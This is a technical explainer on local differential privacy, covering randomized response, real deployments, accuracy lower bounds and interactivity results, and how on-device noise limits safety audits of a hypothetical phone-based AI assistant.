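# Local differential privacy before cloud training: accuracy costs and safety audits

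## Adding noise on the data owner's device, and what a safety audit needs

In local differential privacy (LDP), each data owner, whether a person or an institution, adds random noise to their data before anyone else receives it. Each message is unreliable on its own, but the collector can combine many of them to estimate totals and averages or train a model. LDP suits owners who do not trust the collector with raw data. Central differential privacy, which is more common, requires that trust because the collector stores the raw data and adds noise only to the results it publishes.

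Apple has used LDP to learn which emojis people type and which websites drain their batteries, and researchers have applied it to training machine-learning models. The noise reduces accuracy, and many studies have measured by how much. A safety audit checks a model or the data behind it for harmful behaviour, unequal treatment or faulty data, and may need different information from the same messages. Some audits need a total, in which the noise averages out, but others need one person's actual record, and averaging can't remove the noise from a single record.

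### One record, from the phone to the auditor

Suppose an AI assistant runs on the phones of one million owners. On 1,000 of those phones, or 0.1%, the log contains a harmful event, such as a conversation in which the assistant recommended a dangerous dose of a medicine. Software on each phone reduces the log to one value, "yes" if it contains such an event and "no" if it does not. Suppose also that this software makes no mistakes, so any later error comes from the privacy noise.

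One of the 1,000 owners has the true value "yes". Her phone draws a random number and sends "yes" with probability 73.1% and "no" with probability 26.9%. The operator is the company that receives the messages and trains the next version of the assistant in the cloud. It sees only the answer the phone sends, so it cannot tell whether a "no" is the owner's true value or was flipped by the phone.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in 2017, describes a deployed pipeline of this kind. The phone adds noise as soon as an event occurs and stores the noisy version. After a delay, it sends a random sample of its noisy records, up to a daily limit for each use case. The records carry no device identifier or event timestamp. A restricted server discards the IP addresses, shuffles the records, sorts them by use case, computes a histogram and drops every item below a set count. Apple's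 product teams see the resulting histogram. By then nobody at the company can tell whether an emoji record and a web-domain record came from the same person.

To train a model instead of building a histogram, the operator runs its training program on the noisy records, and the finished model depends on the owner's log only through her noisy message. The auditor, who may work inside or outside the operator, can see at most what the operator holds. The table compares this arrangement with the central one, based on the data flows that Khavkin and Toch (2025) describe in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*.

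| Who | Under local differential privacy | Under central differential privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Own raw record | Own raw record |
| Operator | One noisy message per owner | Every raw record |
| Training run | Noisy messages | Raw records, with noise added during training |
| Auditor | Noisy messages and the model | The model and noisy results, plus raw records if the operator opens them |

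The last row matters most for safety work. Under central differential privacy, a true copy of the record exists outside the owner's phone, and the operator can choose, or be ordered by a court, to let an auditor see it. Under LDP, there is no true copy outside the phone for an auditor to examine.

### The two guarantees

A randomized procedure M satisfies ε-LDP if, for every two inputs v and v′ that an owner might hold, and every message y that M might send,

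Pr[M(v) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(v′) = y].

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the message has the same distribution whatever the input, so it carries no information about the input. At ε = 1 a message can be at most 2.72 times as likely under one input as under another, and at ε = 10 about 22,000 times as likely. By Bayes's rule, an observer who sees the message multiplies their earlier odds between v and v′ by the ratio of the message's probabilities under those two inputs, so the odds change by a factor of at most e^ε. The bound holds whatever the observer already knew.

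The central definition of differential privacy applies to an algorithm A that takes a whole database as input. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues, 2013) states that Pr[A(z) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(z′) ∈ S] must hold for every set S of possible outputs and any two databases z and z′ of n entries that differ in exactly one entry. The paper defines the local version as the same condition on a database of size one. Any two different databases of that size differ in exactly one entry, so the condition applies to every pair of them, and the procedure has to obscure everything in the entry.

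One person can change a count over a million people by at most one, so a trusted holder can protect that person at ε = 1 by adding a single random number with a standard deviation of about 1.4 to the count. Without a trusted holder, every phone must add its own noise, and LDP is less accurate because that noise accumulates in the total. Training works similarly in the central case. The standard method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to limit how much that example can change the model at each step, then adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

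Many systems use a looser condition, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Roughly, δ is the probability that the ε bound fails.

### Randomized response at ε = 1

The 73.1% in the example comes from randomized response, the basic local mechanism for a yes/no value. *A Comprehensive Survey on Local Differential Privacy Toward Data Statistics and Analysis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) explains it with the question "Are you a smoker?" Each respondent tells the truth with probability p and gives the opposite answer otherwise. A smoker therefore answers "yes" with probability p, and a non-smoker does so with probability 1 − p. The ratio p/(1 − p) may not exceed e^ε, and setting the two equal gives p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1). At ε = 1, that is 2.718/3.718, or 0.731.

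If an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a respondent smokes, a "yes" should raise that estimate to 73.1%, and no reply can make the observer more certain than that.

The collector can still estimate the share of smokers, because it knows how often respondents lie. If the true share is f, the expected share of "yes" answers is λ = fp + (1 − f)(1 − p), and solving for f gives

f = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

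If 30% of respondents smoke, 40.8% of the answers should be "yes". Subtracting 0.269 from 0.408 and dividing by 0.462 gives 0.30. In a real survey, the share of "yes" answers, λ, varies around its expected value, and dividing by 0.462 increases that variation.

Richer data need only a longer version of the same method. To count emojis, Apple has the phone encode the emoji as a row of 1,024 bits with a single 1, then flip each bit independently with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1). The rows for two different emojis differ in two places, so each place can use half the privacy budget ε. Apple set ε = 4, so the phone flips each bit 11.9% of the time.

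### Post-processing, composition and the privacy unit

Once a phone has sent its noisy message, no computation on that message can weaken the privacy guarantee. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues state this property, called post-processing, for any function of a private output. The operator's estimate, the trained model, the model's answers and the auditor's statistics are therefore all covered by the ε of the original messages. Owners need not trust anyone who handles their messages later, but an auditor also cannot shift the odds about one owner's true answer beyond the bound set by ε.

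Each new message about the same data weakens the privacy guarantee because, by the rule of composition, the ε values of successive releases add up. Suppose a phone answers the same question eleven times at ε = 1, with fresh noise each time. The total is ε = 11, and a collector who takes the majority answer will be right about 95% of the time. Apple limits the number of records per day to slow this accumulation.

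Under these two rules, an auditor with a new question can reanalyse the old messages without further privacy loss, provided that those messages contain relevant information. Otherwise the operator has to go back to the data owners and use more of their privacy budget. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues call a protocol noninteractive if it fixes all its questions before any answers arrive, and they observe that noninteractive protocols account for most of the practical appeal of local methods. Audits, however, tend to be interactive, with one finding prompting the next question.

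An ε value is hard to interpret without knowing the privacy unit, which may be one label, one record, or everything an owner contributes. *PrivSTD* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two units for location data. Event-level privacy hides a single report of where someone was at a given time, while user-level privacy hides the person's whole trajectory. Event-level privacy may let a commuter plausibly deny being somewhere on a particular morning but still leave their home address visible.

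The unit causes most confusion when the data owner is an institution. In federated learning, institutions or devices train on their own data and send the operator summaries or model updates instead of records. Some papers use "LDP" for a narrower guarantee than the one defined above. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it by comparing two client datasets that differ in one sample. In the baseline method the paper aims to improve, a client turns each example into a vector, shrinks the vector to a length of at most R, averages the n vectors in each class and adds noise to the average. The noise is proportional to 2R/n because changing one example can move the average at most that far.

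If the client is a hospital and the examples are its patients, the noise hides whether any one patient was in the average, but not the average itself. With 1,000 patients in a class, the operator may learn quite precisely what is typical of that hospital. To hide everything the hospital sends, the noise would have to cover a change in all n examples at once, which can move the average by 2R. That takes 1,000 times as much noise at the same ε and δ. The patients also have to trust the hospital with their raw records, and it in effect runs central differential privacy on its own premises, whereas a person who randomizes everything they send trusts nobody. Both arrangements are called LDP, sometimes with the same ε, and an auditor could compare hospitals far more easily under the patient-level version.

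### From Warner's survey to present deployments

The statistician Stanley Warner proposed randomized response in 1965 to get honest answers to embarrassing questions. In the version Kasiviswanathan and colleagues describe, respondents give the correct answer with probability 2/3 and the incorrect one with probability 1/3, which corresponds to ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, in modern terms. In 2003, Alexandre Evfimievski, Johannes Gehrke and Ramakrishnan Srikant published a privacy definition for such schemes that is equivalent to local differential privacy. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition of central differential privacy in 2006.

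The conference version of *What Can We Learn Privately?* followed in 2008 and set out the local model as a general way of computing. Its main result on that model bears on audits as well as on learning. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that local algorithms can learn exactly those classes of patterns that a learner could find by asking only for approximate averages over the population, never seeing an example. (The equivalence ignores polynomial differences in the amount of data.)

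Google made the first large deployment of local differential privacy in 2014 with RAPPOR, which collected homepage settings, crash reports and lists of running processes from the Chrome browser, partly to study malware. Apple and Microsoft followed in 2017. Khavkin and Toch report that Google retired RAPPOR in 2021. Desfontaines's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* gathers the published privacy parameters.

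| Deployment | What it measures | Local ε | Privacy unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Windows | Time spent in particular apps | 1.672 | One user for six hours |
| Apple Health | Which types of health data people use | 2 | One user for a day |
| Apple emoji suggestions | Popular emojis | 4 | One user for a day |
| Apple QuickType | New words that many people type | 16 | One user for a day |
| Google Gboard keyboard | New words for its vocabulary | 10 | One word |

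The ε values are hard to interpret without the column beside them. Microsoft's 1.672 adds up to about 6.7 over a full day. A Gboard user may contribute up to 60 words in 60 days, so simple addition gives 600 for that period, although Google also mixes users' messages together before analysis, which strengthens the protection against anyone who sees only the mixture. Khavkin and Toch reviewed 140 publications on local and central systems and found a median ε of 0.1 in academic work, 2.7 in commercial deployments and 5.8 in governmental and non-profit ones. The phone assistant's ε = 1 is therefore stricter than the commercial median but looser than the academic one.

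Desfontaines lists Microsoft's collection as active. Apple's continues in some form. Apple states in a privacy notice dated 14 September 2026 that it may use "privacy-preserving techniques" to collect aggregate trends from users who opt in, and its *Device Analytics & Privacy* lists differential privacy as one of them. Google has been moving work from the device to the server. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, of October 2026, announces a federated system that does this and lets outsiders verify the privacy guarantee.

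The best-known central deployment of differential privacy is the 2020 United States census. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce banned added noise from all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, expects the order to make future releases either far less useful or unsafe. The order does not apply to data that companies collect from phones.

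### Four audit tasks

An auditor of the phone assistant may have to test the finished model, compare groups of users, estimate how often the harm occurs, or inspect individual records. These tasks require different data.

To test the finished model, the auditor gives it prompts and scores the answers, checking, for example, whether it recommends a dangerous dose when a user describes certain symptoms. This requires access to the model, a set of prompts and an agreed standard for a safe answer. If the auditor writes the prompts, the test uses no owner's records, and the privacy noise affects the results only through its effect on the model during training. Prompts that resemble what people really ask do require owners' data. In 2025 Apple described how it learns the popular requests for Genmoji, its AI-generated emojis, in order to evaluate its models on representative cases. Phones report,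 with noise added, whether they have seen a given fragment of text, and Apple sets the noise so that it can detect a term only if hundreds of people use it. By design, this method would miss a dangerous request made by only a dozen people.

To compare groups, an auditor needs at least two facts about each person. For example, checking whether the assistant gives dangerous advice more often to older users requires a record that joins each owner's age group and yes/no value. To compare error rates, the auditor also needs the correct answer. Under LDP, the phone must either randomize the combination as a single answer with four possible values or split its privacy budget between two questions. If the phone sends the facts through separate channels, as Apple does for its different uses, the auditor can't match them. Group membership is often sensitive too. LinkedIn estimates its users' race and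 ethnicity to measure bias in its AI features, and Desfontaines records that it protects this step with differential privacy at ε = 4.5 per user.

An auditor needs only a total to estimate how often harm occurs. Each owner, or each owner in a random sample, sends one value, and every phone must use the same definition of the harmful event. Local methods can in principle provide this estimate, because it is an average and no individual answer has to be true. However, the auditor is looking for a share of 0.1% among answers that are false 26.9% of the time.

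Inspecting single records requires information that LDP withholds. An investigator studying why the assistant recommended the dangerous dose needs the unaltered conversation and probably the version of the model that produced it. A reviewer looking for planted examples in the training data needs to see each example as its owner sent it and to know that the owner did not make it up. At ε = 1, a phone with any other log would have been at least 37% as likely to send the same message. Apple faced a similar problem when it built a feature that learns which places people photograph most. *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* notes that malicious contributions are hard to detect when nobody can see individual contributions, and that a hostile user could spoil the final histogram. Apple addressed this with Prio, a cryptographic method for checking contributions without reading them.

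## How much information survives the noise

The accuracy of an average of noisy answers depends on ε, the number of owners, and how many separate facts the collector wants from each. Simple algebra gives the exact error for one yes/no question. For richer data, statisticians have proved limits on accuracy that hold for every way of adding noise.

### The error of one estimated share

Here π is the true share of people whose value is "yes" and p, as before, is the probability that a phone reports the true value. Under randomized response, the collector's estimate, π̂, equals the average of scores given to the reports, where each "yes" scores p/(2p − 1) and each "no" scores −(1 − p)/(2p − 1). At ε = 1 these scores are 1.58 and −0.58. The expected score is then 0.731 × 1.58 − 0.269 × 0.58 = 1 for an owner whose true value is "yes" and 0 for an owner whose true value is "no". The estimate π̂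 is therefore unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over many repetitions.

The scores vary partly because people have different true values, which contributes a variance of π(1 − π). The rest comes from the phone's random choice. A yes/no message that is true with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the scoring divides this by (2p − 1)². Substituting p = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) gives e^ε/(e^ε − 1)². Because the phones randomize independently, averaging over n of them divides the total by n, so

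n · Var(π̂) = π(1 − π) + e^ε/(e^ε − 1)².

At ε = 1 the noise term is 0.92, while π(1 − π) is at most 0.25. The noise term stays the same when "yes" is rare, which makes rare harms especially hard to measure.

For one million people at ε = 1, the noise alone gives the local estimate a standard deviation of about 0.00096. A trusted holder adds only one random number, which the Laplace mechanism draws from a two-sided exponential distribution. The noise in the share then has a standard deviation of √2/(nε), or about 0.0000014. The local estimate is typically off by about 960 people, and the trusted holder's by about 1.4.

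This gap widens as n grows, because central noise shrinks as 1/n and local noise only as 1/√n. Local collection would need about 460 billion people to match the noise level that central collection achieves with one million. The practical loss is smaller if the million people are a sample from a larger population. When half of that population would answer "yes", sampling alone gives the estimated proportion a standard deviation of 0.0005. Adding central noise barely changes this figure, while adding local noise raises it to 0.00108.

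The effective sample size, which is the number of noise-free records that would give equal precision, measures the same loss. When π = 0.5, it is exactly n(2p − 1)². In that case, a million answers at ε = 1 give the same precision as about 214,000 true ones. At ε = 0.1, the median in the academic work that Khavkin and Toch reviewed, they give the same precision as about 2,500.

### A limit on every mechanism

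When ε is small, no other mechanism does fundamentally better than randomized response. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) proved this in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* by asking how well anyone could tell, from the noisy messages alone, which of two populations the data came from.

Suppose the raw records follow either a distribution P₁ or a distribution P₂. The total variation distance between them, TV(P₁, P₂), is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If 50% of people would answer "yes" in one population and 51% in the other, it is 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures the average evidence that one record provides in favour of the true distribution, and it adds up over independent records. Once the owners have randomized their data, the messages follow new distributions M₁ and M₂. For any ε-LDP mechanism, these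 satisfy

KL(M₁‖M₂) + KL(M₂‖M₁) ≤ min{4, e^(2ε)} · (e^ε − 1)² · TV(P₁, P₂)².

If the two populations differ in only a fraction TV of their members, the probability of a given message can change by a relative amount of at most about (e^ε − 1) · TV. The bound squares both factors because KL between two nearby distributions grows with the square of their relative difference. It holds even where the raw divergence is infinite, as when one population contains a value that never occurs in the other and a single raw record could reveal which population it came from.

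For the populations with 50% and 51%, one raw record contributes 0.0004 to the two-way divergence. At ε = 0.1, one noisy message contributes at most 0.00000135, about 300 times less. Randomized response comes close to that limit, at 0.0000010. The collector needs 10,000 true answers, or about 4 million noisy ones, for the one-point gap to equal two standard errors.

An estimator that reliably found π to within half a percentage point could also tell these two populations apart. If the messages are too similar for anyone to do that, no such estimator exists. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright, 2016) uses this argument, known as Le Cam's method, to show that for ε up to about 0.66 the effective sample size falls from n to at most 4ε²n. This is usually shortened to nε², which gives the scaling without the constant. Halving a small ε therefore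 quadruples the number of owners the collector needs. The constant is loose, and above ε = 0.5 the limit has no effect because 4ε²n exceeds n, so the exact variance formula is a better guide for a single yes/no question.

These are minimax results, meaning they describe the best possible mechanism and estimator on the population that is hardest for them. They also assume bounded data, such as yes/no values, whereas salaries and time spent in an app have no natural ceiling. If the collector knows only that the variance is at most 1, local privacy worsens the best achievable squared error in the mean from about 1/n to about 1/√(nε²). With a million owners at ε = 1, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,000 true records. The phone has to cut off large values before adding noise, since the noise must hide the largest value that remains. Lowering the cutoff reduces the noise needed but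 distorts the mean more. Estimating the median avoids this extra loss, and Duchi and colleagues gave a method with an effective sample size of, again, about nε².

### A thousand attributes

In many problems with d dimensions, the effective sample size falls further, to about nε²/d. With a million records, 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1, it is about 1,000.

Suppose the operator wants to know the share of "yes" answers to each of 1,000 unrelated questions, and each owner has a total budget of ε = 1. If every phone answers every question, composition leaves ε = 0.001 for each answer. A million such answers to one question carry a quarter as much information as one true answer. If each of the million phones picks one question at random and uses its whole budget on it, every question gets about 1,000 answers, which carry as much information as about 214 true ones. The loss scales as predicted, with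 a constant of about 0.2.

The type of noise therefore matters much more with many attributes than with one. The standard approach adds independent Laplace noise to every coordinate. For vectors of length at most 1, Duchi and colleagues showed that this gives an average squared error of order d²/(nε²), while the best mechanism achieves d/(nε²). At d = 1,000, n = 1,000,000 and ε = 1, the Laplace error is of order 1, so the estimate is about as inaccurate as a guess of zero. The better mechanism sends a random point on a large sphere, and the point is more likely to come from the half facing the owner's vector as ε rises. On real drug-use data, a related mechanism had about one-fifth the mean squared error of Laplace noise.

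Whether the effective sample size is divided by d also depends on which parts of the record are private. In the 2013 paper, Duchi and colleagues studied linear regression where the collector already knows the inputs and owners randomize only the outcome. If the inputs are well spread, the effective sample size is about nε², with no division by d. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes/no outcome, hiding both the inputs and the outcome means dividing by d again.

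### Larger values of ε

Most of these results concern ε of about 1 or less, but Apple has used values of 4 and 16. The limits still hold for larger ε if (e^ε − 1)² replaces ε², but at ε = 10 that factor is nearly 500 million, which makes the limit useless.

Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, found the rate for every ε. When the d coordinates are independent, the effective sample size is, up to a constant,

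n · min{ε, ε², d} / d.

The proof treats privacy as a limit on communication. An owner's messages can carry only about min{ε, ε²} units of information about the record, and describing d unrelated coordinates takes about d units. The limit holds no matter how many messages the owners and the collector exchange. For ε ≥ 1, a simple method reaches this limit by having the phone pick about ε coordinates at random and use a privacy budget of 1 for each.

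The table gives effective sample sizes for a million owners. The figures for one question are exact for randomized response when π = 0.5, and those for 1,000 attributes are accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| ε | One yes/no question | 1,000 independent attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 10 |
| 1 | 214,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 929,000 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 999,800 | 10,000 |

Raising ε to 4 nearly eliminates the accuracy loss when asking one question, but less than 1% of the information survives when collecting 1,000 unrelated attributes. An operator could reasonably consider the same ε acceptable for a usage statistic but far too noisy for a detailed profile.

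Relaxing the guarantee to (ε, δ) does not avoid these limits. Nuradha and George (2026), in *Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms*, derived limits of the same kind for every δ. Grosse, Saeidian and colleagues (2026), in *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions*, point out that in the local model, unlike the central one, δ does not improve accuracy. They suggest that many deployments choose large values of ε, which give weak protection, because small values reduce accuracy so much.

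Their alternative protects owners only against observers who assign every possible value at least some minimum probability c, an assumption LDP doesn't make. If c is large enough, this weaker guarantee requires no extra samples. For a yes/no question at ε = 1, their formula gives a threshold of about 37%. If each answer is at least that common, phones can send true answers without added noise, which shows how much weaker the guarantee is. It would also do little for the phone assistant, because with a harm that affects 0.1% of owners, c can be no higher than 0.001, and almost as many samples would be needed as under LDP.

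### What averages cannot teach

The limits so far concern how precisely a collector can estimate given quantities. The limits on learning a pattern follow from a result by Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, who proved that local learning is equivalent to learning from approximate averages. Their proof uses Michael Kearns's statistical query model, in which a learner submits a function g that assigns each record a number between −1 and 1, along with a tolerance τ, and receives some number within τ of the population average of g.

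Owners can answer such a query by computing g on their own records and adding noise, and the collector then averages their answers. The number of owners needed grows as 1/(ε²τ²). If g takes only the values −1 and 1, and the learner wants two standard errors to equal 0.05, randomized response at ε = 1 needs about 7,500 owners. A million owners, each answering once, can therefore serve about 130 queries.

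The harder half of the proof shows the converse, that a learner with only averages can imitate the private messages. The learner runs the owner's randomizing procedure on an arbitrary dummy record to get a candidate message. By the definition of LDP, a real owner would send that message with a probability within a factor of e^ε of the dummy's. The probability for a randomly chosen owner is itself a population average, so the learner can estimate it with a statistical query. It then keeps or discards the candidate, keeping likelier messages more often, and repeats until it keeps one. The imitations follow nearly the same distribution as real messages, so an algorithm that can learn from the messages could also have learned from averages. Each imitation takes about e^ε attempts, or about 22,000 at ε = 10, so the equivalence restricts systems with a large ε much less.

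Some patterns don't show up in averages. In the parity problem, each record holds d random bits, and its label depends on whether the number of ones in some hidden subset of the bits is odd or even. The label is uncorrelated with the parity of every other subset, so testing a wrong guess reveals nothing about which guess is right, even if the wrong guess is off by only one bit. Statistical query learners cannot solve the problem with 2^(d/3) queries or fewer if each has a tolerance of at least 2^(−d/3). For d = 60, about a million queries, each accurate to about one part in a million, would not be enough. A learner with access to raw records needs only a number of them roughly proportional to d. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues constructed a centrally private learner that needs only modestly more, so the obstacle is local noise, not privacy in general.

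Parity is an extreme case, and most known noise-tolerant learning methods work from averages. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, adjusts the model at each step by an average over examples. The equivalence does not rule out gradient descent, but it holds only up to polynomial factors. A method that needs n² records where another needs n may be useless to an operator with a fixed number of users.

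### Why some problems need several rounds

Gradient descent also needs the average gradient at the current model for each step, and that model depends on the answers from previous steps. An operator that collects all its messages in one round cannot request these gradients as training proceeds.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues used an artificial problem, masked parity, to show that a second round of questions can greatly reduce the number of records needed. In half of the records, the label reveals whether one particular bit belongs to a hidden subset. In the other half, the label is the parity of the bits in that subset, and a single unknown switch determines whether all of those labels are flipped. With two rounds, the collector can learn the subset from d averages, where d is the number of bits, and then use it to ask about the switch. With only one round, the collector must write the question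 about the switch before it knows the subset, and it needs exponentially many records to learn the rule accurately.

The same is true of more natural problems. In *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation*, Daniely and Feldman (2018) proved that non-interactive local methods need exponentially many records to learn linear separators, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, or decision lists, which are chains of if–then rules. Interactive local methods can learn both with a polynomial number of records.

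Those hard cases might have been separators that barely divide the two classes. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *Interaction is Necessary for Distributed Learning with Privacy or Communication Constraints*, largely resolved this uncertainty by studying separators with a large margin γ, meaning every example lies well clear of the boundary. An interactive protocol can learn them in about 1/γ² rounds with a polynomial number of records. A one-round protocol needs a number of records exponential in either the dimension or a power of 1/γ, unless the rule it learns is barely better than guessing. Similar bounds apply to fitting linear models with a general convex loss function.

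Several common tasks work in one round, including counts, histograms, least-squares regression and principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data. Regression and principal component analysis need only simple statistics, such as averages of products of two features. Dagan and Feldman note that public unlabelled data can make one-round learning of large-margin separators efficient. An operator that already has many typical inputs and needs only private labels is therefore in a much better position.

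Even a second round may not be enough. For every number of rounds k, Joseph, Mao and Roth constructed a problem that can be solved in k rounds with exponentially fewer data owners than in k − 1 rounds (*Exponential Separations in Local Differential Privacy*, 2019). They found another exponential gap between protocols in which each person speaks once and those in which people may answer repeatedly. The statistical query equivalence can also fail when people answer repeatedly, because it assumes that the ε values of a person's messages add up to the total budget. If the guarantee instead covers the whole exchange directly, some protocols can learn things that cannot be learned efficiently from averages, though the known examples are contrived.

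Deployed systems mostly use one round because waiting for phones to reply is slow. An operator that stores noisy records and trains on them for many passes still uses a one-round protocol, since it doesn't query the owners again. If phones send noisy gradients during training, the protocol has many rounds, but each owner must divide their privacy budget across the rounds or take part in only one.

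### From worst cases to a particular neural network

In the mean-estimation results that give nε²/d, d counts unrelated quantities in the data. A neural network's parameters are not such quantities, so using their number as d misuses the formula. It would make training look hopeless: a model with a billion parameters, trained on data from a million owners at ε = 1, would have an effective sample of one-thousandth of a record. Different parameter settings can also produce the same predictions, so a network may predict well without an accurate estimate of any particular set of weights.

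The assumption that coordinates are independent matters a great deal. Duchi and Rogers give an example where a known pattern and one hidden bit determine all d attributes of a record. The phone can randomize only that bit, and the collector can reconstruct everything else. With 1,000 attributes and a million owners at ε = 1, the data are then as informative as about 214,000 true records, compared with a few hundred if the attributes were independent. In another of their examples, only one of d averages differs from zero. The error still grows with d in the worst case, but once n is large enough, the collector can use half of the owners to find the nonzero coordinate and the other half to measure it, which removes the factor of d. Text and images contain many correlations, but a mechanism benefits only if its designer knows which ones to use.

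Duchi and Rogers concluded that the field needs measures of how difficult particular problems are. *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018) develops such measures and argues that the usual one, Fisher information, is wrong for this setting. Fisher information measures how sharply the raw data change when the quantity of interest changes. If that quantity is the share π of people who answer yes to a yes/no question, Fisher information is 1/(π(1 − π)), which is very high when π is near zero. This is misleading under LDP because the noise term in the variance formula does not shrink with π.

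The rates also assume that owners' records are independent draws from one population and that ε covers each owner's whole contribution. If each person sends 50 records under a guarantee that covers one record at a time, n is no longer the number of people and the results need reworking. Even when every assumption holds, a minimax lower bound shows only that some population is hard. It cannot predict a given network's accuracy on a given dataset, which researchers have to measure by training the network.

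The bound on telling two populations apart is more useful here because it holds for any specified pair and, by post-processing, for any model trained on the messages. Suppose two populations of a million owners differ in 0.1% of their records, and each owner sends one message at ε = 0.1. Someone guessing which population the messages came from, starting from even odds, would be right at most about 53% of the time. The same limit applies to someone who sees only a network trained on those messages, whatever its size or architecture.

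## Training on noisy records, model updates and text

Before the operator trains its model, noise can be added to the raw record, to features the device computes from the record, to an update to a model the device has trained, or to text the device has rewritten. The later the noise is added, the more work the device can do on true data first, but the stated ε may then cover only one image, one weight or one word instead of everything the owner contributes. Reported accuracies for systems with a stated ε of 1 or less range from about 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, to within about a percentage point of noise-free training. Some of the best results come from systems whose ε covers only a small part of what an owner contributes, or whose stated ε is wrong.

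### Raw records

In the simplest scheme, the device adds noise to every field and sends the record once. Qin and Bai (2026) tested this scheme on two public datasets in *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging*. One has 2,768 records with eight health attributes and a diabetes label. The other covers 4,653 employees, with eight attributes and a label for whether each left the company. The privacy guarantee covers each person's whole record, including the label.

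The device adds Laplace noise to the features and applies randomized response to the label. If it divides ε equally among the eight features and the label, as Qin and Bai do in their experiments on curves, each value gets ε/9. At ε = 1, the device reports the true label only 52.8% of the time and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 25 to a feature that lies between −1 and 1.

Classifiers trained on noisy records can do worse than guessing, so a second group of owners tests them. On the diabetes data, the operator trains 30 weak classifiers on samples of 60 noisy records and sends each classifier to 60 owners who have not contributed a record. Each of these owners runs the classifier on her own true record and uses her whole privacy budget to report only whether the prediction was right, through randomized response. In a step called model reversal, the operator reverses the answers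 of any classifier that seems to be right less than half the time. Model averaging then combines the classifiers, giving more weight to the better ones.

With 60 such reports at ε = 1, the estimate of a classifier's accuracy has a standard deviation of up to 14 percentage points. That is imprecise, but one yes/no answer still reveals far less about an owner than nine separate values of the same quality. The table gives the average accuracy over 500 random splits of the data, and its last row is close to noise-free.

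| ε | Diabetes: ordinary training | Diabetes: reversal and averaging | Employees: ordinary training | Employees: reversal and averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.2% | 56.6% | 51.8% | 55.9% |
| 0.5 | 53.7% | 65.5% | 56.4% | 65.6% |
| 1 | 58.4% | 65.7% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 10 | 65.7% | 65.7% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 77.0% | 70.5% | 70.3% |

The new method appears to gain a lot at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, but accuracy on both datasets then stays near 65.7% up to ε = 10. On the diabetes data at ε = 5, four methods have the same average error to two decimal places. Classifiers that had learned different patterns would be unlikely to agree so closely, so these most likely give everyone the more common answer, which would be right about two-thirds of the time. If so, model reversal helps mainly by choosing between "yes for everyone" and "no for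 everyone", which requires only one average. Such a classifier would be useless for finding people with diabetes, even at 65.7% accuracy.

Noise on the features also causes an error that adding more owners does not remove. In linear regression, adding noise of variance v to a feature of variance s² multiplies the fitted slope by s²/(s² + v), however many records there are. When ε = 10 is divided nine ways, v is about 6.5. A feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has s² = 0.33, so its fitted slope is about 5% of the true one. When such a model receives a true record, the features barely affect its prediction, which stays close to the constant term. The bound that Qin and Bai prove includes the same effect. Three of its four terms measure the mismatch between noisy and true data and do not depend on the number of training records.

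An operator that knows how much noise the devices added can correct for this mismatch. *Modulated learning for private and distributed regression with just a single sample* (Vepakomma, Reisizadeh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for linear regression when each device holds one record. The correction is simple because least-squares regression needs only averages of products. If a device sends x + z instead of x, and the noise z has variance σ², the expected square is x² + σ². The operator subtracts σ², and the errors in its gradient then average to zero. As more devices take part, the estimated slopes approach the true ones.

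The devices also add a cosine wave with a random phase to the features, and the operator subtracts its average effect too. According to the paper's variance formula, the wave only increases the error at a given ε, so the benefit seems to come from the correction.

Vepakomma and colleagues ran five regression tasks with 840 to 20,190 records, treating each record as one device, at values of ε from 0.5 to 10. Without noise, ordinary least squares explains 99.9% of the variance in the easiest task and 38.9% in the hardest. At the smallest values of ε, a one-shot version, in which each device sends a single message, was often the most accurate method. As ε grew, a ten-round version became more accurate than the one-shot version on most tasks, because each round then had enough privacy budget to be useful.

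The correction removes the bias but leaves a large random error. The experiments scale each feature to a standard deviation of 1, but at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ the noise has a standard deviation of at least 4.8. With 2,284 devices, as in one of the five tasks, the estimated covariance of two features would typically be off by about 0.5, compared with a variance of 1 for each feature.

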